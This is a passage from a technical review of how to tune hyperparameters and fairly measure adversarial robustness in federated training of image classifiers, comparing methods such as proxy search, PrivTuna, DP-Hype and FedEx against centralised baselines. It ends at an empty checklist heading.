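Someone training on pooled data can try a few dozen combinations of learning rate, adversarial share and batch size, and keep the one that does best on held-out images. Zizzo and colleagues concluded that such a fine-grained search isn't always feasible in a federation, because the data are not readily accessible. They called for training routines that work more widely, but didn't propose a way to tune the existing routines. Researchers in ordinary federated learning have developed several tuning methods, but evaluated them by clean accuracy, which is a poor guide to robustness.

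### Checks that only the clients can make

People who train on pooled data usually start by counting the images in each class, looking for wrong labels and checking the range of the pixel values. The person running a federated server can't do any of this directly.

Without class counts, the skew across clients is hard to estimate, and so is the number of local epochs that is safe. Accuracy is also hard to interpret. If 90% of a clinic's scans are healthy, a model that always predicts "healthy" has 90% clean accuracy there, and 90% robust accuracy too, because no attack can change its prediction.

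Zizzo and colleagues mention wrong labels as a further complication. When an image is mislabelled, adversarial training makes the model learn the wrong answer for every image within the perturbation budget, rather than just for that one image as in ordinary training.

The budget can also make labels wrong. Suppose a lesion on an X-ray is 10 brightness levels brighter than the surrounding tissue. With a budget of 8, an attacker can darken the lesion by 8 levels and brighten the surrounding tissue by 8, leaving the lesion 6 levels darker than the tissue. Adversarial training would then penalise the model for missing a bright lesion that the image no longer shows.

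Hospitals and banks can make these checks themselves. The server can send them a short script that counts the classes, prints the lowest and highest pixel values before the attack, and displays fifty images perturbed at the proposed budget. Local staff then report whether the labels are still correct. Phone owners won't do this, so a cross-device federation has to check the budget on similar public images.

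### What a search costs

Every combination of settings needs its own federated run. For example, a grid of four client learning rates, four adversarial shares, three numbers of local epochs and three batch sizes has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. At 2,500 rounds each, as on FE-MNIST, the search would take 360,000 rounds, or 250 days at one minute per round. With three users per round, each of the 3,500 users would train about 309 times.

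The server also has no pooled validation set, so the clients have to evaluate each model. Measuring robust accuracy takes far longer than measuring clean accuracy because the client has to attack every test image first, and it is impossible for clients that can't run attacks.

Few clients are available at a time, and they differ. For a second illustration, suppose robust accuracy varies between clients with a standard deviation of 15 points, and one configuration is truly 6 points better than another. Six points is roughly the difference between shares of 0.5 and 0.8 on FE-MNIST. If a separate random group of n clients tests each model, the standard error of the difference is

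15 × √(2 / n)

With three clients per configuration, the standard error is 12 points, twice the 6-point difference that the server needs to detect. Reducing the standard error to 3 points, half the difference, takes 50 clients per configuration.

Asking the same clients to test both models is much more efficient, because both models tend to do badly on a client with difficult images. If the correlation between a client's two results is 0.8, ten clients are enough for the same precision. On phones, this means sending both models in one session, before the phone goes offline. Using the same clients doesn't remove the variation between training runs, since two runs with identical settings can differ by a few points.

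### What noise does to a search

*On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Kuo, Thaker and colleagues, 2022) measured how much such noise matters in ordinary training. The experiments used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FE-MNIST, and two text datasets, with separate clients for training and validation. The number of validation clients ranged from 100 for CIFAR-10 to almost 10,000 for a dataset of Reddit posts.

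Kuo and colleagues' main method was random search. They drew 16 combinations of settings at random, trained a model with each for up to 405 rounds (6,480 in total), collected error rates from a sample of validation clients and kept the combination with the lowest error. The settings included the client learning rate, the batch size and three settings of an Adam-style server update. They then measured the chosen model's error on all the validation clients.

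With small samples of clients, the median error of the chosen model rose by up to 8% on CIFAR-10 and up to 2% on the other datasets. Sampling about 100 clients gave nearly the same result as a full evaluation. CIFAR-10 has only 100 validation clients in total, so this result is more informative for the other three datasets.

Sampling did more harm when the clients' data differed, and the most harm when some clients were more likely to report than others, as happens when newer phones are online more often. Kuo and colleagues simulated this by favouring clients on which the current model did well. On CIFAR-10, the chosen model's error then reached 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Many poor models made no errors on a few clients. A model that always predicts "cat" would do this on a client that has only cats, and it would also look perfectly robust there.

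Privacy rules add deliberate noise. Differential privacy requires enough randomness in the published figures that nobody can tell with confidence whether a particular client took part. The privacy budget limits how much the figures can reveal, and a smaller one is stricter. Papers usually write it as ε, like the perturbation budget, so it is q here. In the simple scheme that Kuo and colleagues used, the average size of the noise added to each accuracy is

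M / (q · c)

where M is the number of evaluations and c is the number of clients in each. With 16 configurations, 100 clients and q = 1, the noise averages 16 percentage points. At q = 0.1 it averages 160 points, more than the whole range of possible accuracies, and random search often failed on CIFAR-10 even with all 100 clients.

More elaborate search methods were more sensitive to noise. Hyperband trains many configurations briefly, drops the worst and trains the rest for longer. BOHB does the same but uses earlier results to decide what to try next. Without noise, one of these two was the best method on every dataset. When Kuo and colleagues sampled 1% of the clients and added privacy noise at q = 100, the previously best method became the worst on every dataset.

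Dropping configurations early has another drawback in adversarial training. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, runs with many local epochs gained robust accuracy faster at first and lost it later. Hyperband could therefore keep these runs and discard the better ones even if every measurement were exact.

Widening the search can also make tuning worse. With noisy evaluations, Kuo and colleagues got worse results from a wide range of server learning rates than from a narrow one, presumably because the wide range contained more bad values that could score well by chance.

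All of these results concern clean error. Robust accuracy is usually closer to 50% than clean accuracy is, so its sampling error is larger. For a client with 20 test images, the standard error is about 7 percentage points at an accuracy of 90% and about 11 at 35%.

### Why clean accuracy picks the wrong model

Measuring clean accuracy takes much less compute than measuring robustness, so one option is to tune by clean accuracy and test robustness at the end. Shah and colleagues chose the number of local epochs for their baselines by clean accuracy. The table shows some of their results under plain averaging.

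| Run | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NIN, 5 clients, fixed E, 50 rounds | 67.1% | 27.8% |
| NIN, 5 clients, decaying E, 50 rounds | 66.5% | 34.8% |
| NIN, 5 clients, fixed E, 100 rounds | 64.9% | 35.0% |
| VGG-9, 2 clients, fixed E, 20 rounds | 67.6% | 39.3% |
| VGG-9, 2 clients, fixed E, 50 rounds | 70.1% | 35.4% |

Choosing between the two 50-round NIN runs by clean accuracy would select the fixed schedule, which has 0.6 points higher clean accuracy but seven points lower robust accuracy. With VGG-9, the selected run after 50 rounds had higher clean accuracy than the one after 20 rounds, but its robust accuracy was almost four points lower.

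The problem is worse for the share of adversarial examples used in training. These examples generally lower clean accuracy, so a search that maximises clean accuracy tends towards a share of zero. Among Zizzo and colleagues' FE-MNIST models, such a search would choose ordinary federated averaging, which had no robustness.

A better rule is to set a minimum clean accuracy in advance, then choose the most robust model that meets it. With a minimum of 65%, this means choosing the decaying schedule from the two 50-round NIN runs. All candidates have to be tested against the same attack at the same test budget, or a model can seem the most robust simply because its attack was weaker.

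### Tuning on public data

The server can avoid most of these obstacles by searching on public data that resemble the clients' data. Kuo and colleagues call their version one-shot proxy random search. It has two steps:

1. Run the whole random search on the public data, for both training and evaluation.
2. Train one model on the real clients, using the best configuration found.

The search uses only public data held on the server, so it reveals nothing about the clients, takes none of their time, and needs no client sampling or privacy noise. The real clients take part in only one run.

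The result depends on how well settings transfer between datasets. Kuo and colleagues trained the same 128 configurations on all four of their datasets and found that settings transferred well between the two image datasets and between the two text datasets. Settings chosen on a badly matched dataset could be worse than random ones. But when evaluations on the real clients were noisy enough, even choosing an image classifier's settings using text from a programming forum worked better than relying on those evaluations.

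For adversarial training, the public data have to match the clients' data in more respects. The budget and share that worked for Zizzo and colleagues on MNIST failed on FE-MNIST, even though the two datasets seem similar. They had the same trouble with the pooled FE-MNIST data, so a server with public images of all 62 classes could probably have found the problem without involving any clients.

To choose the number of local epochs or the client learning rate, the server has to divide the public data among simulated clients. These should have about as many images as the real clients and be about as skewed. If nobody knows how skewed the real clients are, it is safer to search on a mild split and a severe one and choose settings that work on both.

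The computation moves to the server. Kuo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments took about 25 hours on one GPU, with a small network and ordinary training. Ten-step PGD would raise this to roughly 275 hours, which is still practical for most organisations.

### Combining settings that clients find alone

Where no suitable public data exist, each client can search on its own data and send only the result. Mitic, Pyrgelis and Sav (2024), in *How to Privately Tune Hyperparameters in Federated Learning?*, tested this for 10 to 50 clients and built a system called PrivTuna to do it under encryption. PrivTuna works as follows:

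1. Each client trains on its own data with every combination in a grid and records the validation accuracy of each.
2. It encrypts its settings and accuracies and sends them to the server.
3. The server combines the encrypted settings without being able to read them.
4. The clients jointly decrypt the combined result, which becomes the shared configuration.

Mitic and colleagues compared several ways of combining clients' settings on four image datasets and checked the results against a full federated grid search. When the clients had similar data, a simple average of their settings came close to the settings the grid search found. The average worked less well when their data differed.

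Suppose, for example, that four clients find that their best learning rates are 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.05, and a fifth client, with unusual data, finds 0.5. The average is 0.132, which suits none of them. Density-based clustering groups values that lie close together and ignores isolated ones, so it would return 0.04. On non-IID data, density-based clustering came closest to the grid search in 95 of 144 experiments, and the next best method did so in 25.

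The search takes no communication rounds, but each client has to train 24 to 49 models. With ten-step PGD, training 49 models takes as much computation as training about 539 ordinary ones. The encryption hides each client's settings but not the combined result, and an outlier in one client's data can noticeably change which settings are best.

A client also can't find out on its own how many local epochs are safe. With only one client, averaging leaves the model unchanged and there are no other clients to drift away from, so 800 rounds of one epoch and 40 rounds of twenty epochs amount to the same 800 epochs of training, apart from any resetting of the optimiser between rounds. Twenty epochs per round would therefore look harmless in a local search, although it lowered robust accuracy by more than eight points in the five-client NIN experiments.

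The server learning rate raises a similar problem. A lone client that takes one local step per round can't separate the effect of the server's rate from that of its own, because only the product of the two affects the model update. It also can't measure how the server rate changes the influence of whichever clients take part in a round.

Mitic and colleagues nevertheless used the clients' results to set the server's learning rate and momentum, and clustering gave values close to those from the federated grid search. They fixed the client learning rate at 0.01 and used two local iterations per round, so the clients had little chance to drift apart. Their results don't show that the method would work with long rounds or with attacks.

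Local runs are still useful for ruling settings out. A client can find that a learning rate makes training diverge, that its hardware runs out of memory during PGD, or that an adversarial share of 0.5 keeps its model from learning anything. Local runs are less reliable for choosing weight decay or a stopping point, because a model trained on one client's small dataset is likely to overfit sooner than one trained on all clients' data.

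### Voting on settings

*DP-HYPE* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) adds formal privacy guarantees to the local search. Training and testing many configurations under differential privacy would use up the privacy budget quickly. The budget for each run shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so each of the 144 combinations in the grid above would get about a twelfth of it.

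In DP-Hype, the clients vote instead:

1. The server publishes a list of candidate configurations.
2. Each client trains on its own data with every candidate and votes for the k best. Liebenow and colleagues use k = 5.
3. Each client adds a little random noise to its votes.
4. A secure summation protocol adds up the noisy votes, so the server learns the totals but not who voted for what.
5. The server picks the candidate with the highest total.

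Replacing one client's data can change at most 2k entries in the list of totals, by one vote each. The privacy loss therefore depends on k and not on the number of candidates. That loss is only from choosing the settings, and the training that follows needs its own privacy protection.

The noise is the same size whether 10 or 250 clients vote. At a privacy budget of 1, the total for each candidate has noise with a standard deviation of 12.5 votes. (Liebenow and colleagues list this figure as a variance, but it fits their privacy formula only as a standard deviation.) They prove that the chance of picking a bad candidate is at most

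(b · σ / (g · √π)) · exp(−g² / (4σ²))

Here b is the number of bad candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The gap g is the number of votes for the least popular good candidate minus the number for the most popular bad one. With 95 bad candidates, the bound is about 25% for a gap of 50 votes and below one in a million for a gap of 100.

The gap can't be larger than the number of clients. In a federation of ten hospitals, even a unanimous vote produces a gap of 10, which is smaller than the noise. Most published experiments on federated adversarial training use ten clients or fewer, and at that size the result of the vote would be close to random unless the clients accepted a much looser privacy budget.

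Liebenow and colleagues tested DP-Hype with 50, 100 and 250 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a table of census records. Each of the 100 candidates combined a learning rate, a learning rate decay and a momentum value, and most were deliberately poor. With IID data, the chosen settings came close to the best candidate even with small privacy budgets. The results were worse when the clients differed more, partly because the votes were spread over more candidates. Liebenow and colleagues acknowledge that the candidate that works best for the whole federation may get no votes because it doesn't look good to any single client.

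The procedure was fast in ordinary training. With 50 clients and CIFAR-10, each client took 131 seconds to evaluate all 100 candidates, and the vote took another 17 seconds. Ten-step PGD would increase the evaluation time to about 24 minutes. For robust training, the clients would have to vote by robust accuracy on their own held-out images, and each would need enough images to tell the candidates apart. Like PrivTuna, the vote can't tune local epochs or the server learning rate, because clients that train alone can't judge these settings.

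### Adjusting settings within one run

FedEx tries out many configurations during a single federated run, so it needs no separate search and can observe the effects of averaging. The server keeps a probability for each configuration, with all of them equal at the start. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. Each client receives the shared model and the probabilities, draws a configuration at random and trains with it.
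2. It returns its weights, the configuration it used and its loss on held-out local data.
3. The server averages the weights as usual.
4. The server lowers the probability of configurations whose loss was above a baseline and raises the probability of those below it. The baseline comes from the losses in earlier rounds.

The clients reveal a loss figure in every round, which would be expensive under differential privacy. The additional communication is negligible.

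FedEx's inventors reported better accuracy than standard searches for the same amount of training. Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) examined it more closely in *Federated Hyperparameter Optimization through Reward-Based Strategies*, using CIFAR-10 with IID data and 27 configurations of dropout, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They tried three rules for how strongly the server changes the probabilities, with every client taking part in each of 200 rounds.

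| Update rule | Accuracy with 4 clients | Accuracy with 30 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 72.1% | 42.4% |
| Adaptive | 68.9% | 64.2% |
| Aggressive | 49.2% | 69.2% |

The best rule for four clients was the worst for thirty, so FedEx itself needs tuning. The initial baseline also mattered. It is zero by default, and a loss is never negative. If a configuration reduces the loss from 3.0 to 2.7 in the first round, FedEx still scores it as 2.7 worse than the baseline and lowers its probability. When Nakka and colleagues set the initial baseline to the loss before training, accuracy with the adaptive rule rose by 4.3 points with four clients and 5.5 points with thirty.

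With the aggressive rule and four clients, FedEx settled on a single configuration in fewer than ten rounds. It hardly tried the best configuration under any of the three rules. Nakka and colleagues trained each configuration separately to get a true ranking, and its correlation with the ranking of the final probabilities was below 0.2 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones). These problems appeared with IID data and full participation, which should be the easiest conditions for FedEx.

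Adversarial training would probably make them worse. All the configurations contribute to one shared model, so a client that trains with few adversarial examples can report a low loss on a model that other clients made robust. If clients report their clean loss, FedEx will tend to favour weak attacks. If they report their loss under an agreed attack, FedEx can still favour configurations that help early and do harm later. Shah and colleagues saw this pattern with long local training.

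### A workable order of decisions

Nobody seems to have tested proxy search, PrivTuna, DP-Hype or FedEx on robust accuracy. The tuning order below is therefore based on what is known about each setting, and it needs few full federated runs.

1. **Agree on the goal.** Before any training, the members decide on the test budget, the test attack and the lowest acceptable clean accuracy. Each organisation looks at images perturbed at that budget and checks its pixel range. None of these decisions should change after the results come in.
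2. **Fix whatever doesn't need a search.** Set the PGD step size to a fraction of the perturbation budget, take weight decay from a well-tested centralised recipe and leave the server learning rate at 1. Use one local epoch per round if the connections allow it.
3. **Search on public data.** Divide public images among simulated clients and try about 16 random combinations of client learning rate and adversarial share, including some that start with a low share. Rank them by robust accuracy among those that meet the minimum clean accuracy, and keep the best two. If no public data are suitable, local runs at the clients can at least narrow the range of learning rates.
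4. **Run short pilots with the real clients.** About 300 rounds for each of the two finalists should show whether training fails to start or diverges. If the share increases at round 200, the pilot has to run past that point. The pilots are too short to choose between numbers of local epochs, because the damage from long local training appears late.
5. **Do one full run and save models along the way.** Have the same clients test the saved models under the agreed attack, about 100 of them in a large federation and all of them in a small one. Include clients that are rarely online.
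6. **Change one setting if the result is poor.** If robust accuracy fell late in the run, resume from an earlier model with a lower client learning rate, or with fewer local epochs if E was above 1. If it never rose much while clean accuracy did, try a higher adversarial share.

With FE-MNIST's 2,500 rounds per run, two pilots and two full runs take 5,600 rounds, less than 2% of what the full grid would need. If the federation has to meet a formal privacy budget, every reported accuracy uses up some of that budget. In the scheme that Kuo and colleagues used, four evaluations by 100 clients at a privacy budget of 1 would each carry noise of 4 points on average. With that much noise, the federation could detect a failed run but not choose reliably between two good ones, so it should make the finer choices on public data.

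## Testing robustness and building a fair centralised baseline

After training, participants must measure how robust the federated model is and how much robustness they lost by not pooling their data. A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high. A badly matched centralised baseline can make the robustness gap look too large, too small or even negative.

### How strong the attack has to be

Accuracy under one attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the model on more images. Extra PGD steps help when the gradient changes direction between steps, and random restarts help when the attack fails from some starting points. With restarts, an image counts as correctly classified only if every attempt fails. If one attempt has a 10% chance of fooling the model on an image, forty independent attempts have a 98.5% chance of fooling it at least once.

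The drop of 10 to 20% that Zizzo and colleagues saw on FE-MNIST under 100 PGD steps and 40 restarts is most likely in percentage points. The best federated model would then fall from 33.7% to between 14% and 24%. The centralised model also lost accuracy, but they gave no separate figures, so the size of the robustness gap under the stronger attack is unknown. The drop probably didn't come from the extra steps letting the attack change pixels further. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white and can move in only one direction, so 40 steps of 0.01 already cover their range of 0.3.

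AutoAttack, the standard combination mentioned earlier, leaves the tester with fewer choices. It consists of four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-T does the same with a different loss and aims for particular wrong classes.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong class.
- Square alters random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the model's outputs and no gradients.

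An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, a face classifier trained with a privacy defence was tested at a budget of 0.031. Its accuracy was 88.0% under Square, 34.9% under FAB-T, 3.0% under APGD-T and 2.2% under APGD-CE, but its overall accuracy was zero because at least one attack succeeded on each of the 1,024 test images.

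For adversarially trained models, the difference between a good PGD attack and AutoAttack is usually much smaller. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the difference at about one point for a 40-step PGD attack. This attack also takes much less compute than AutoAttack, so it makes sense to use PGD for choosing between saved models and AutoAttack for the final figure.

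### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, a model's gradients mislead an attack, so the model looks robust when it isn't. The two-pixel classifier from the first section can illustrate this. It gave the correct label when 2 × (first pixel) − (second pixel) − 130 was above zero, and PGD fooled it by moving the pixels from (100, 60) to (92, 68).

Suppose the classifier now rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 4 before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its random start of (103, 55). After rounding, the score there is 208 − 56 − 130 = 22, so the classifier appears to have withstood the attack. But the image (92, 68) still gives a score of −14, so the adversarial example still exists and the rounding has only stopped PGD from finding it.

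A tester can look for gradient masking in several ways. If a model withstands gradient attacks on an image, it should also withstand attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square, and adversarial versions of the image made on another model. PGD should do at least as much damage as one-step FGSM, but in the results of Dang and colleagues it does less. With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so a model that still classifies better than chance under attack must be masking its gradients.

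*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) applies the first of these checks to centralised models on CIFAR-10. The full AutoAttack suite found no adversarial examples that its two APGD attacks had missed, which is consistent with there being no masking but doesn't rule it out.

A malicious participant can also make accuracy under standard PGD misleading, as Zizzo and colleagues found.

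### Attacks by participants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. This threat is realistic under federated averaging, even when outsiders can reach the model only through an app, because the server sends the whole model to every client that takes part. An attacker only has to join, train honestly and keep a copy.

Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, measured how much this access helps an attacker. They trained models with 40 clients on non-IID data, and half of each client's training examples were adversarial. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and a collection of real and fake news articles. To simulate an attack by a participant, they ran ten-step PGD on the shared model. They simulated an outsider by training a separate model from a different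 random seed, generating adversarial examples on it and testing the shared model on those examples.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Under attack by a participant | Under attack by an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CelebA | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| Fake news | 61% | 0% | 61% |

A federation that tested only against outside attackers would report 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even though any of its own members could reduce accuracy to 30%. These figures aren't comparable with results at 8/255, because Kim and colleagues limited the total change to the image (an ℓ2 budget of 4.5) rather than the change to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget allows every pixel value to change by about 21/255.

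Kim and colleagues also gave each client its own mixture of several shared models. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attacks by participants rose to 48%, while clean accuracy fell to 66%. The attacker's mixture differed from the victim's, so part of the gain may come from attacks transferring less well. An attacker who learned the victim's mixture might do more damage.

*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* also covers this case and includes former clients as possible attackers. It links the success of a transferred attack to how similar the attacker's and victim's class distributions are.

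The main objection to white-box testing comes from Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*. They argue that products such as Google's keyboard encrypt or wrap the model, so users can't easily extract it even though it runs on their phones. But participants still have their own data. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 100 clients, Li, Gao and Wang trained a substitute model on the data of three clients. They then ran AutoAttack on the substitute, and more than 80% of the examples that fooled it also fooled the federated model. That figure counts only images that both models classified correctly before the attack, and the federated model had no adversarial training.

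Encryption may protect the model file on a phone, but a hospital that runs the model on its own servers can copy the file. White-box accuracy is therefore the figure to report first, followed by accuracy under transfer attacks.

### What the two training runs must share

The centralised baseline should differ from the federated model only in how training combines the data, because any other difference can create or hide a robustness gap.

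The centralised and federated models have to share the same architecture. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) shows how much this matters for a related question, how far adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model. The difference was only 7.6 points when the comparison used ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture, so more than a third of the apparent loss came from comparing different networks. The normalisation layers should match too, because a gap between federated and centralised models may otherwise come from averaged batch statistics in one and group normalisation in the other.

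The federated and centralised models should train on the same total set of images. If each of five clients holds out 1,000 of its 10,000 images for validation, the centralised model should train on 45,000 images rather than 50,000. Pretrained weights, synthetic images and shared public data should be used in both runs or in neither. If only the federated clients receive extra public images, the added data can hide a robustness gap caused by the averaging.

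The centralised and federated models should have the same training budget, share of adversarial examples and test attack. The tester also has to run the attack afresh on each model, because adversarial images made on the centralised model will usually do less harm to the federated one. Reusing them would make the federated model look more robust than it is.

The optimiser is harder to match, because the best one for pooled data may not suit training on clients. Zizzo and colleagues trained their centralised FE-MNIST model with Adam instead of SGD, so some of its lead over the federated models may come from Adam. Running the baseline with both optimisers would separate the effect of the optimiser from that of centralised training.

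Unequal tuning can produce a robustness gap by itself. If the settings in a search give robust accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of twenty settings is on average 3.7 points better than one picked at random. A centralised model with twenty attempts will therefore tend to beat a federated model with one, even if averaging does no harm. However, difficulty of tuning is a real disadvantage of federation. The clearest solution is to report two centralised baselines, one tuned with as many attempts as the federated model had and one tuned with a full search.

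Federated and centralised training can use the same amount of gradient computation but make different numbers of successive updates. In the five-client CIFAR-10 split, one epoch processes every image once in both settings. With batches of 32, each client makes 313 successive updates per local epoch, while the centralised model makes 1,563, five times as many. A centralised batch size of 160 would equalise the number of updates too, but the batch sizes would then differ.

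The rule for choosing which saved model to test can matter more than any of this. Comparing the best centralised model with the last federated one could make a late fall, like the 13-point one in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, look like a robustness gap between the two kinds of training. A sound procedure, used in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, is to measure accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images after every epoch, keep the best model, and run AutoAttack on it with the full test set. A federated run can do the validation check every few rounds instead, as long as both runs have about the same number of saved models to choose from.

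Training a second federated model on an IID split of the same data helps to explain a robustness gap between federated and centralised training. The difference in robustness between the centralised model and the IID model comes from local training and averaging. The remaining difference, between the IID model and the original federated model, comes from differences between the clients' data.

A real federation can't build the centralised baseline, since that would require pooling the data. It can instead run the whole comparison on public images divided among simulated clients, and treat the result as an estimate for its own data. It can also measure what its members gained by joining. In Kim and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, clients that trained adversarially on their own reached 30% clean accuracy, compared with 80% for the federated model.

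### Comparing models at equal clean accuracy

Li, Gao and Wang found that a federated model can be more robust than a centralised one when the two have the same clean accuracy. They divided the data evenly and at random among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a small convolutional network. They measured robustness with ten-step PGD without random restarts, at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet200.

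They reported each model's results twice, once after full training and once when its clean accuracy reached a chosen level: about 80% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 72% for the small network and 50% on ImageNet200. The table lists the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy, then their robust accuracy.

| Data and network | Training | Stopped early | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Centralised | 81.2%, 23.3% | 89.5%, 46.1% |
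| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Federated | 80.1%, 36.4% | 81.1%, 39.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Centralised | 73.2%, 20.9% | 76.8%, 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Federated | 72.9%, 25.5% | 72.9%, 24.4% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet-50 | Centralised | 50.0%, 31.2% | 55.6%, 32.8% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet-50 | Federated | 50.2%, 38.3% | 54.9%, 41.1% |

With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the federated model leads by 13 points of robust accuracy when both models stop early and trails by 7 after full training. The order reverses because the early stop came midway through the centralised model's training, when it still had 23 points to gain, while the federated model was nearly finished and had less than 3 points left. The small network shows a similar but smaller reversal.

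Li, Gao and Wang conjecture that the fully trained centralised model is more robust largely because its clean accuracy is higher. The ResNet-50 figures don't fit this conjecture well. Clean accuracy rose by only 8 points after the early stop, so this increase can account for at most about 8 points of the 23-point gain in robustness. The rest must come from images that the model already classified correctly when clean and later learned to classify correctly under attack.

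On ImageNet200, however, early stopping can't explain the lead. The federated model is ahead by 7 points when both models stop early and by 8 after full training, when their clean accuracies are almost the same.

The clients used SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and no momentum, while the centralised model used 0.01 with momentum of 0.9. The optimisers may differ less than they appear to, because over a long run both settings take steps of about the same size. Robust overfitting is another possible explanation, since the centralised model gained more than 5 points of clean accuracy after the early stop but less than 2 points of robust accuracy.

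Averaging might also help the federated model. Centralised training often averages a model's weights over the course of training too, and Bartoldson and colleagues did this for their most robust models. Averaging the ImageNet200 baseline's weights in the same way would show whether the federated model still has an advantage. The comparison also needs a stronger attack and several repeated runs, because the current figures come from single runs under a fairly weak attack.

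The amount of training also differed between networks. If the adversarial runs were as long as the ordinary ones, the federated ResNet-50 trained for 400 rounds with ten clients and five local epochs, which amounts to 200 passes over CIFAR-10, the same as the centralised model. The small network trained for 600 rounds with one local epoch, or 60 passes, compared with 200 for its baseline.

Which models to match depends on the question.

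| Question | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| How much robustness does federation cost? | Train both models fully and choose each by validation robust accuracy |
| Which method makes better use of limited computation? | Give both the same number of forward and backward passes |
| Which model should we deploy if clean accuracy must reach 80%? | Take the most robust model from each method that reaches 80%, however long it trained |
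| Is a federated model more robust at the same clean accuracy? | Vary the adversarial share or training budget in fully trained models, and compare the resulting curves |

On CIFAR-10, the centralised ResNet-50 that stopped early would not meet a minimum accuracy of 80% for deployment. The fully trained version has higher clean and robust accuracy than the federated model.

### How robust the best centralised models are

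RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests robust models with AutoAttack. In Bunzel's survey of it, published in July 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model at a budget of 8/255 dates from 2024 and has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The average over all 98 models is 53.44%. The table compares the top model with smaller networks under AutoAttack at the same budget.

| Model | Source | Robust accuracy |
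|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ten-step PGD training | *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) | 46.95% |
| ResNet-18, a faster training method | *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* | 50.45% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% |
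| WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | Bunzel | 75.28% |

The last row adds a step after training to the model in the row above. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) replaced any internal value close to its average with the average itself. Clean accuracy hardly changed. They acknowledge that this masks gradients, because no gradient passes through the replaced values. They also tested the method with black-box attacks and with an attack tailored to it. The tailored attack reduced robust accuracy slightly, but it stayed well above that of the original models. Anyone who prefers a figure without this complication can use 73.71%.

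A federated PreActResNet-18 with 47% robust accuracy would match the same network trained on pooled data, so it would have no robustness gap, but it would still be 28 points below the record. Much of that difference comes from scale. The record-holding WideResNet-94-16 has more than 300 million weights and trained on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic images. The 800-epoch federated NIN run by Shah and colleagues processed 40 million images, counting repeats.

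Few clients could run such a network, let alone attack it ten times for every batch. The synthetic images are also a problem, because their generators produce pictures like those in CIFAR-10. A federation with private X-rays would need a generator for X-rays, and its members might be unable to pool the data to train one. Comparison with a small-network baseline measures the robustness lost to averaging, but leaves out the larger networks and extra data that a central trainer could use. A paper that reports only the small gap to this baseline can therefore understate how much robustness federation loses in practice.

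Even the best possible model would not reach 100% accuracy on adversarial images. Bartoldson and colleagues had three people classify the adversarial images that fooled their best model, and estimated that people would classify about 90% of the whole attacked test set correctly. Many of the remaining images no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some looked like a different class. The estimate is rough because all three participants were members of the research team.

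### Individual clients and repeated runs

An average over clients can hide a client with hardly any protection. If nine clients of equal size have a robust accuracy of 40% and the tenth has 5%, the average is still 36.5%. Zizzo and colleagues weighted their FE-MNIST average by the number of test images, which gives the smallest clients the least influence. Also reporting the unweighted average and the robust accuracy of the worst 10% of clients would make such cases visible.

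Some of the spread between clients is sampling error, especially when each client has few test images. Kim and colleagues report standard deviations across clients of 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CelebA for attacks by participants. Such figures are easier to interpret when reported with the number of test images per client.

Repeated runs matter because results can vary between them, sometimes widely. The PreActResNet-18 result of 46.95% has a reported spread of 0.54 points, and the ResNet-18 result has a standard deviation of 0.20 over four runs. The ResNet-18 method includes a safeguard against catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness that can happen when training uses one-step attacks, which need little compute. Without the safeguard, about half the runs suffered this loss, so a single run could have made the method look either excellent or useless.

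With a standard deviation of 0.5 points per run and three runs each of federated and centralised training, the standard error of the robustness gap is about 0.4 points. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the standard error rises to 1.6, and a measured gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Federated runs have extra sources of variation, because the choice of participating clients and, in a simulation, the division of the data are also random. Each repetition should change all of these along with the starting weights. The spread across clients in one trained model does not measure the variation between runs.

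### A checklist for the comparison

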